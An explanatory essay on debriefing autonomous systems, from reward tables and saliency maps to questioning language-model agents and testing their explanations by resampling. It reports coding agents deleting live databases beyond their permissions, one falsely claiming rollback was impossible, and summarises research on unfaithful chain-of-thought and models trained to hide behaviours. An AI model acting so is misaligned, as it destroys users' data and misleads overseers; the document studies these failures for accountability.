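$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here *Q(s, a)* is the total reward that the controller predicts if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *Q_c* is the part that comes from reward type *c*, such as safety. In a hypothetical example, the hospital robot reaches a junction as someone approaches with a trolley, and it can either hold or go.

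| | Safety | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Go | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Hold minus go | +4 | −3 | +1 |

The robot holds because the four-point advantage in safety outweighs the three-point loss of time. This explanation directly answers a contrastive question and also shows that the decision was close. The robot would have gone if going had saved more than one extra point of time.

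Such a table is hard to take in when there are a dozen kinds of reward. A shorter version, which Sado and colleagues list as the minimal sufficient explanation, includes only enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. If holding also gave half a point for a smoother ride, the explanation could leave that out, because safety alone outweighs the lost time.

Because the controller chooses by adding up these numbers, the table accurately shows which part decided the choice. It doesn't show why the controller predicted 6 for safety. The numbers are also forecasts, so the group should compare them with what happened. If the trolley was moving away from the junction, the safety forecast may be at fault. A label can also suggest more than its reward measures. "Safety" may cover only a penalty for collisions, in which case the robot would lose no points for frightening patients. Engineers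 usually have to build in the decomposition before training, so a debriefing can't rely on it unless someone planned ahead.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image or scene most affected the controller's output, often as bright patches. For the robot at the junction, a bright patch over the trolley would suggest that the controller had detected it. If the trolley is dark and a poster on the wall is bright, engineers have a reason to investigate. The map is better suited to checking whether the controller detected the trolley than to explaining why the robot held, because it doesn't show whether the trolley counted in favour of holding or going, or whether it affected safety or time.

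Causal chains are meant to explain an action by results that lie several steps ahead. An engineer draws, or software learns, a diagram of how actions lead to later results, and the explanation follows the path from the action to the reward. For the charging stop, the path might run from charging, to a fuller battery, to reaching the distant wing without another stop, to an on-time delivery. Such explanations are easy to understand because people often explain their own actions by what they make possible. But a diagram that describes the hospital correctly can still be wrong about why the controller chose to charge. The controller may have learned to charge whenever it passes a free dock. To find out, the engineer can cancel the second delivery in the recorded case and see whether the robot still stops.

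Sometimes operators mainly want to know whether a decision was typical. Software can pick out a few short clips from thousands of hours of operation to summarise how the controller behaves. One common approach is to choose moments when the choice of action matters most, using the gap between the highest and lowest estimates:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the junction the gap is only 1, so that moment would probably not make the selection. A moment when holding scores 9 and going scores 1 has a gap of 8, so it would be selected. This method efficiently shows what the controller does when the stakes are high by its own estimates. But an operator who sees only dramatic clips may misjudge how the controller behaves on an ordinary morning, and if the controller wrongly scores a dangerous moment as routine, the summary will omit it. For a debriefing, it makes sense to add some randomly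 chosen clips and some that resemble the disputed case.

### Which display helps people most?

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment by the Oregon State group that later developed After-Action Review for AI. The experiment compared reward decomposition with saliency maps. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which a learned controller drives a tank surrounded by four areas and repeatedly chooses which one to attack. They divided 124 people without AI training among four versions of the display: saliency maps, bars showing the predicted rewards of each type, both, or neither.

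In two-hour sessions, participants went through 14 of the controller's decisions. For each one, they predicted the choice, then saw the actual choice and any explanation their version gave. At the end, they described how they thought the controller worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

Only people who had both displays wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had neither. For predictions, the reward bars helped more than the saliency maps, but success varied greatly from one decision to the next in all four groups, so neither display was better overall. Having both also has a drawback. Gu and colleagues cite the same experiment as an example of explanations adding to people's mental load.

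The researchers also found no evidence that any group got better at prediction as the study went on, which is more worrying for debriefing because it relies on explanations of past decisions helping people anticipate later ones. The decisions varied in difficulty, however, so some learning could have gone unnoticed. The researchers suspected that the controller was part of the problem because it had no explicit model of future events that people could learn, so their later studies used a *StarCraft II* player that looks ahead.

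The experiment also shows how much the choice of measure matters, because the combined display did well on written descriptions but didn't make people reliable predictors. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider set of measures, examining how the type of explanation affects performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and people's preferences in a spaceflight simulator. Measuring these separately is sensible, because astronauts might prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their flying. However, performance and workload during a task matter less once the flight is over, so the type of explanation that clearly does best in such a simulator might not be the best choice for a debriefing.

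Until there is better evidence, a group can choose the display based on the question it wants to answer. The reward table shows the operator why the robot held rather than went. If the operator suspects that the robot never registered the trolley, a saliency map is a reasonable place to start.

### Language models that narrate another system's logs

Debrief had a very small vocabulary, but it tested the reasons it gave by rerunning the decision. The Lincoln Laboratory tool and several systems that Gu and colleagues review use a language model to discuss a robot's log in fluent English, without any such test.

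Zhang and others (2023) found that people preferred a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour to explanations built from fixed rules. Participants found the chat helpful when the robot was behaving suboptimally, which is when a debriefing is most likely. González-Santamarta and others (2023) gave a language model a robot's logs and ran into significant problems with accuracy. The system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and others (2024) searched the logs for relevant entries before the model answered. Its explanations were clear but not consistently accurate.

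Language models have improved a great deal since these studies and would probably make fewer mistakes with the same logs today. But a better model can't recover a reason that the log doesn't contain. Suppose a hospital log shows a fire door opening at 9:01 and the robot turning into the tunnel at 9:02. A language model may explain that the robot turned because the door had opened. That explanation sounds plausible, but the log shows only that one event came after the other. The search step can cause a similar error if it finds the entry about the door and misses the one about the closed corridor.

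The narrator can explain an agent's actions much more easily when the log includes the decision logic. One of the Minecraft agents that Gu and colleagues provide follows a decision tree, and the software records the current phase, the active branches and the chosen point in the tree with each event. A language model can find in those entries why the agent was chopping wood. Another agent in their testbed runs on a language model and can write new code during the game when a player asks for something unfamiliar. That agent has no decision tree, so a narrator would have to rely on the instructions, the code and the agent's actions.

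It is probably better to let the language model handle the conversation and have other software find the reason. When the supervisor asks why the robot didn't use the main corridor, the language model can turn the question into a constraint like those Krarup and colleagues use. The planner then looks for a plan that uses the corridor and finds none, and the language model reports this along with the log entry that shows the corridor as closed. If nobody can rerun the planner, the tool should give the times of the log entries it relied on, so that the engineer can check them, and label any inferred reason as a guess.

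## Questioning a language-model agent about its own actions

The language model in a tool such as ARCADE works from another system's records. When the agent is a language model, the operator can question the model that acted, which seems much closer to debriefing a human wingman. Operators already do this, particularly after an agent has deleted something. The model may have no more information about its decision than anyone else who has read the transcript, even though its answers tend to sound frank and well informed.

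### What happens when an operator asks

Suppose an agent books a hotel five miles from a conference when a room was available across the road. The operator asks, "Why did you choose that hotel?" The software adds the question to the end of the transcript and sends the whole text to the model, which writes a likely continuation. The model has no separate memory of making the booking, so another company's model could give the same answer from the same transcript. If the instructions set a limit of £120 a night and the distant hotel cost £95, "because it was within budget" is a likely answer whether or not price determined the choice.

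A model can answer questions about its past actions even without a transcript of them. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which ChatGPT apologised for advice it had never given about hiring a giraffe. An operator who asks about yesterday's run in a new chat will get the same kind of answer, so the question has to include the full transcript.

A self-report is a model's statement about its own states, reasons or behaviour. Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes calling a self-report introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that this causal link must not run through the model's own output. A reason that the model infers from reading what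 it wrote earlier therefore doesn't count as introspective.

An answer that fails these tests can still be useful, because a model that reads well may find the one instruction that mattered in a transcript of several hundred pages. But any capable model could do this, so such an answer deserves no extra weight for coming from the agent.

### What the model might know beyond the record

The model could have two advantages over an outsider in explaining its actions. It has the same learned weights that produced the action, so it may be good at predicting its own habits. It also recomputes much of the original run's internal activity as it rereads the transcript, and its answer could in principle draw on that activity. Both advantages depend on using the same model version, and the second also requires a complete transcript. Some services remove the chain of thought before the next question,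 so the model rereads a different text from the one it had before it acted.

Researchers call this possible advantage privileged access. They usually test for it by comparing a model's reports about itself with another model's reports about it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and others trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In a more direct test, Lindsey added a pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, while a model handled a simple request. The model could sometimes name the concept when asked whether it noticed anything unusual, even though nothing in the text revealed it.

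Other results point the other way. The survey reports that when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Comsa and Shanahan had found that a model could correctly identify the temperature at which it had written a sentence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and others gave other models the same prompt and sentence and asked them to guess the temperature too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were no better at identifying their own temperature than other models'. They were apparently judging by the style of the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature, whatever the real setting.

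The survey calls the evidence mixed, which seems right, but the tests differ from an operator's situation. They used short, artificial tasks, and in Binder's case the model had special training. None of them involved asking an agent why it took one action in the middle of a long job. Until someone shows otherwise, an operator should assume that the agent interprets its transcript much as a well-informed outsider would, perhaps with a small advantage.

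### Reasoning written before and after the action

An operator has two sources for an agent's reasons: the chain of thought it wrote during the run and its answers to follow-up questions. Only the chain of thought could have helped cause the action, because the answers came afterward. This is a good reason to read the chain of thought first, though the model may have already settled on the action and written its reasoning to fit.

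Operators can use follow-up questions to ask about things the chain of thought leaves out. For example, an agent choosing a hotel may write several pages about room sizes and never mention the hotel across the road. But a follow-up answer that agrees with the chain of thought doesn't independently confirm it, because the model usually has that reasoning in its context when it answers. An engineer can remove the reasoning from a copy of the transcript and ask again. If the answer changes, the earlier agreement probably came from the model reading its own reasoning.

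In one small comparison, explanations written after a model's answer were a better guide to what it would do than reasoning written first. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had GPT-4 Turbo summarise news stories and give medical suggestions, with an explanation either before or after each answer. Human annotators then checked whether the points in each explanation held for similar new cases. For news, they held 81% of the time when the reasoning came first and 89% when the explanation came afterwards. For medical suggestions, the figures were 51% and 59%. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but the result is a reason not to dismiss an explanation only because it came later.

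### The planted-hint test

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's decision, so researchers plant a reason and check whether it appears in the model's explanation. Miles Turpin and others introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these features swayed the models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought.

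Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a recent version on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Put the same question again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

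The third step matters most. If the model changes its answer to the hinted one, the hint very probably caused the change, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint omits what the operator would want to know.

Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Averaged over the hints, the models switched to the wrong answer between 20% and 45% of the time, which produced 10,276 cases to check. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it was not clearly higher for larger models.

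The result depended heavily on how the reasoning was checked. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method counted a hint as acknowledged if the text contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. This method gave an overall figure of 82.6%.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the main judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
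|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result for the professor's opinion is probably the most useful one for an operator. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the main judge did not think the written reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model may note the opinion, appear to work through the question independently, and arrive at the professor's wrong answer. In a debriefing, someone who finds a suspected cause in the chain of thought still has to ask what part it played in the decision.

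These figures can't show whether models are becoming more open about their reasons. An earlier test by Yanda Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's test found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but its hints were more explicit, its judging was looser and the model may have changed.

Models mention hints much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed the model for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young suggests that models suppress the admission. That may overstate the finding, because the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons. Either way, an operator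 who keeps an agent's final messages but discards its reasoning loses most of the evidence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful. A short text can't include everything that influenced a model, so an omission may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. In cases that had failed the hint test, they replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer in over 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint.

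They also drew 128 samples for each question to see whether the models would eventually mention the hint. With the professor hint, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. The other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in data tags or marked by black squares, extra samples barely helped.

The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but it doesn't help much in a debriefing. Most of an operator's questions ask why the system did one thing rather than another. When a hint has changed the model's answer, the hint is the reason it gave the new answer rather than the old one. An explanation that omits the hint therefore fails to answer the operator's question, even if the rest is accurate.

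### Asking directly, and training models to answer better

A chain of thought may omit a hint because nobody asked about it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked a model directly about the effect of a hint. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and had it predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Its answer changed in about half the cases, but it predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. It scored 44 out of 100 on predicting whether the answer would change, no better than guessing.

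The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen on thousands of examples with known results. Its score for predicting whether the answer would change rose to 87. The share of predictions that were right about both the change and the new answer rose from 8.9% to 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 58.1% after training on the same examples. This is some of the better evidence for privileged access, because Qwen predicted its own behaviour more accurately than another model with the same information about it.

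Such results seem unlikely in a working agent, because the training covered only one kind of hint in one kind of question. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites another training method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions. The paper's own training, on experiments with more varied behaviour, carried over better but gave no sign of privileged access.

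A trained copy also differs slightly from the model that acted. Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained the copy to describe it, so an operator who used this method would be questioning the copy. The researchers say that in high-stakes cases people must always check such reports with more rigorous methods. They also worry that better self-reports could lead people to rely on them too much. This seems likely, since people can easily stop checking a source that is right 83% of the time.

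### Explanations that help an observer predict the model

Tests with planted hints show whether a model admits to one particular influence. An operator may care more about whether the model's explanations are useful in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that they are. It also argues that hint tests are becoming less informative about new models because planted hints rarely fool them.

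They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess what the first would answer about a similar case, one that differed in at most two details. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

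$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the share of correct guesses. If an explanation raises it from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78%, compared with the 36% reached using its explanations.

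To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with an outside model's, so a model with no inside knowledge provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

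Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, where the average gain was only 6%.

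These results are a good reason to ask agents for explanations and read them. But the results come from yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, the predictors were language models, and nothing had gone wrong that a model might have had a reason to hide. The results are also averages, so operators still need to check the explanation of any single disputed decision.

### Two deleted databases

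In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the agent a question that began "So you deleted our entire database without permission". The agent agreed, called this "a catastrophic failure on my part", and wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, violated explicit instructions and panicked when queries came back empty.

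The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's own guide described rollback as undoing database changes. If Lemkin had relied on the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to assess. The log could show that queries came back empty and that a deletion followed, but "panicked" is an interpretation, and one that a language model would very naturally produce in a conversation that already contains an angry accusation. An engineer could test part of the claim by rerunning that stage with queries that return data and seeing whether the agent still deletes anything. The confession also drew attention away from the agent's access to live data, without which the deletion could not have happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad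 Masad, said that such a deletion should never have been possible, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database and recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, then asked the agent why it had deleted the volume.

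According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment. It quoted a rule against destructive commands and wrote that it had violated every principle it had been given. It called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible", though Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

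The agent could have taken much of this confession from the record. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports Crane's observation that the rules the agent quoted were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and the project's own. The model had those instructions in its context when it answered. Quoting them afterwards does not show that they influenced the decision, or how the agent came to break them.

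The claim about a wrong guess is more valuable because people can check the cause it gives. The claim gains support if the chain of thought from just before the deletion refers to the volume as a test volume. If the chain of thought doesn't mention this, the model may have come up with the guess after it knew the outcome. Crane put much of the blame on other problems, which Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* describes: the storage provider had asked for no confirmation, the token had far wider powers than Crane knew, and the backups were in the same volume as the data. Those problems would remain even if the next agent guessed correctly.

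### Rules for asking

After an incident, operators should secure the data before asking the agent for its reasons. If the agent claims that the data can or cannot be recovered, they should verify this through the provider's documentation or support staff.

Operators should start questioning from a copy of the transcript as it stood when the run ended, before anyone complained. Once a transcript contains an accusation and an apology, the model is most likely to keep apologizing. Lemkin had earlier asked the Replit agent for an apology email and found lies or half-truths in it. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Goedecke calls forcing a model to admit a mistake "a really bad idea". Operators should also ask each question in a fresh copy, so that one answer doesn't influence the next.

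Open questions come first because they give the model the least to agree with. For the hotel booking, the order might be:

1. "Describe how you arrived at this booking."
2. "Why did you choose this hotel rather than the one across the road?"
3. "Would you have chosen the same hotel if there had been no price limit?"
4. "Would you have chosen the same hotel if it had no swimming pool?"

The last question is a check on the third. If the model tends to say the pool would have changed the choice, even though nobody has reason to think it mattered, its answers about the price limit are very weak evidence.

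None of these questions suggests a motive. "Were you trying to save money?" supplies a reason that the model can accept, and "Did you panic?" supplies an emotion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, as one reason to doubt self-explanations. If the operator suspects a particular cause, it is safer to ask about it neutrally, and about some alternatives in the same words.

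Wording can change an answer, so it helps to ask each question in three or four ways, including one that invites the opposite reply. "Would you have chosen the same hotel without the price limit?" and "Would you have chosen a different hotel without the price limit?" should get opposite answers. If the model answers yes to both, it is probably just agreeing with the questioner.

A single answer is also too small a sample, because the same model can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next. Suppose the operator collects 60 answers, 20 for each of three wordings, and 40 mention the price, 8 mention the guest rating and 12 mention something else. The price is the obvious reason to investigate first, but the counts only measure how readily the model gives each reason. A false reason may well be the most common if it is easy to infer from the transcript.

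Rare answers can be useful too. If the model mentions a reason with probability *p* each time, the chance that it appears at least once in *k* answers is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A reason that the model gives only 13% of the time has about an 89% chance of appearing at least once in 16 answers. Repeated questioning is therefore a good way to collect possible causes that a single answer would miss. It collects false reasons just as readily, so the operator shouldn't pick the most interesting answer and stop there.

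Operators therefore record each answer as a hypothesis, along with a result that would count against it. If the agent says it picked the distant hotel "because it was within budget", they can test this by removing the price limit from the instructions and rerunning the agent many times from the point just before the booking. If it picks that hotel just as often without the limit, the price limit wasn't the reason, even if all 60 answers mentioned it.

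## Checking an explanation by experiment

An operator could remove the price limit and rerun the agent that booked the distant hotel. This would be a counterfactual experiment, which can test a proposed reason from any source, including the agent, a feature-attribution tool or a colleague. With a language model, the experiment relies on resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point and counting how often it acts in a given way.

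### Turning a reason into a test

For the hotel booking, an engineer would take these steps:

1. Turn the reason into a prediction. If the price limit drove the booking, the agent should pick this hotel much less often without it.
2. Fix a yes-or-no question that anyone can answer from a single run, such as "Did the agent book the distant hotel?"
3. Run the unchanged case, say 30 times, to see how often the agent makes the same choice.
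4. Change one thing and run the case another 30 times.
5. Compare the two rates, then test at least one rival reason in the same way.

Suppose the agent books the distant hotel in 24 of the 30 unchanged runs and in 23 of the 30 runs without a price limit. The engineer then notices that the search tool listed that hotel first. When the engineer restores the price limit and moves the hotel to the bottom of the list, the agent books it in only 4 of 30 runs.

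Some difference between two sets of runs will arise by chance. A rough 95% range for the true difference is

$$(p_0 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

Here *p₀* is the rate in the unchanged runs, *p₁* is the rate after the edit, and *n* is the number of runs in each set. Moving the hotel down the list lowered the rate by 67 percentage points, give or take 19, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Removing the price limit lowered the rate by 3 points, give or take 21. The limit was clearly not the main reason, but it could have had an effect too small to detect with 30 runs in each set. With 200 runs in each set, the margin would shrink to about 8 points.

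The unchanged runs are necessary because they measure how often the agent repeats its original decision. If it books the distant hotel in only 2 of 30 unchanged runs, the original booking was largely due to chance, and no edit can lower the rate by enough to measure. A planner or scoring program that always gives the same output needs only one run of each version.

Karvonen and colleagues found a real case similar to the hotel example. They gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was also first on the list. When the show was last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

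### A function with misleading names

The same researchers built a program called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to run such experiments on thousands of cases. In one, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. One function in the script, `randomNum(max, min)`, picks a random whole number from 0 to `max - 1` and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs.

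The investigating model tested whether the names caused the error by renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic. The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. Its other edits narrowed down the cause.

| Edit | Runs with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max`, as `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, as `offset` | 7% |
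| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% |

Neither name caused many errors without the other, but another pair that suggests a range, `upper` and `lower`, still did. The rest of the script made almost no difference. These results are good evidence that the pair of names caused the mistakes, and they let an operator predict similar mistakes in other code. They don't show how the names had this effect inside the model, or what in its training was responsible.

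The last row is harder to interpret. The investigating model considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful, but rejected this because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. Yet that request halved the error rate, perhaps by making Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they score other methods only against the measured results of the edits.

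### What CHIVE does and costs

CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses and writes a yes-or-no question to measure it. An investigating agent then runs about 10 to 15 experiments to test the most likely explanation and its rivals. A separate model answers the same yes-or-no question for every response. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers keep the investigation for their tests if it scores at least 8 out of 10.

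An investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the models that ran it, or $0.90 in a lighter version with fewer experiments and 10 responses per measurement. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study. The prompts were at most 8,000 characters long, so debriefing a long agent run would cost more. Ten experiments of 30 runs each on a 200,000-token transcript would process 60 million tokens. At the researchers' price of $5 per million, that is $300, not counting the agent's output, or about $40 with their discount for text the service has already processed. An operator could afford this after a serious failure such as a deleted database, but probably not for every minor one, such as an odd hotel booking.

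The researchers turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. Because of this gap, chance variation decides few of the labels. The false claims are plausible because each comes from an idea the investigating agent chose to test.

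### Tools that read a model's activations

The experiment takes time and is sometimes impossible to run, so a tool that could find the cause inside the model would be useful. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

An activation oracle is a language model, usually a copy of the model under study, trained to answer plain-English questions about that model's activations. An investigator picks a stretch of the transcript and asks, for example, what the studied model is planning to say.

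A natural-language autoencoder produces a free-form description of the activations at a chosen word. The investigator has to choose which words to look at and work out which descriptions matter, but doesn't need to think of a question.

A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a short label, such as "famous streamers", usually written by another language model. The investigator sees which features were most active at each chosen word.

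To test the tools, the researchers gave a predictor model a transcript and a claim about an edit, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. The predictor either had only the transcript or could also use one tool up to five times. The scores below are for claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

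| Predictor | Transcript alone | With oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers found no benefit with a second target model either, or after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

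In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which is the name of a famous streamer. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. But Gemma had copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

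These tools had done well in earlier tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as geopolitical loyalties, and not to admit to them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported that oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of this general kind. But training a model to have a narrow quirk tends to leave traces of it in the activations even when the conversation is about something else. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the text.

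That strategy fails when the cause is already in the text, as it was with `max` and `min`. The tools then usually detect both the cause and the behaviour, along with much else, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included that connection for only three of the 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

The connection may be missing from the activations, or present in a form that current tools can't extract. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and reports that oracles have blind spots for particular concepts. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most sparse autoencoders are trained on ordinary text, so they may miss concepts that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping track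 of a goal.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a common defence of these tools, which is that they are better for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, described each behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For most debriefings, it makes sense to ask a capable model for possible causes and spend the money on testing them. Activation tools may still be worth trying where no experiment is possible, but this result is a reason to trust them less there.

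### Training a model to predict itself

The researchers also used CHIVE's results to train models to predict their own behaviour. They showed a model its own transcript, described an edit, and asked whether the edit would change what it did. After training on tens of thousands of examples, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B predicted the results of new experiments much better. The improvement carried over to simulated conversations from an auditing program and to questions with planted hints, which the training had not included.

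Such a model can still give unreliable explanations of its decisions. On questions where users gave their own opinion first, the untrained Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false, which is a real improvement. The larger model had always said that removing the opinion would not change its answer, and after training it recognised the user's influence in only 11% of the cases where it existed.

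Overall, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. An operator who can use a strong outside model therefore gains little from training the agent to predict itself.

CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in open-ended tasks, where explanations were less helpful. Before training, the two Qwen models' explanations didn't help any of five predictor models. Mayne and colleagues had better results using yes-or-no questions about short descriptions. After the Qwen models were trained to write CHIVE-style explanations, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The surprising decisions that lead to debriefings are probably more like CHIVE's cases than Mayne's.

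### When an edit misleads

A counterfactual experiment shows the effect of the edit somebody made, which may not be the edit they intended. If the sentence with the hotel's price limit also gives the conference address, deleting the sentence removes both. CHIVE's checks flagged roughly a tenth of its claims because the edit had changed more than one thing. In another tenth, the result didn't replicate when an agent redid the edit from its description.

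An edit can also remove too little. Suppose the agent wrote "the budget is £120" in its reasoning before the point where the engineer restarts it. Deleting the limit from the instructions leaves that note in place, and the agent may keep following it. The engineer can delete the note too, or restart from before the agent wrote it, though an earlier restart gives the run more chances to turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the edit.

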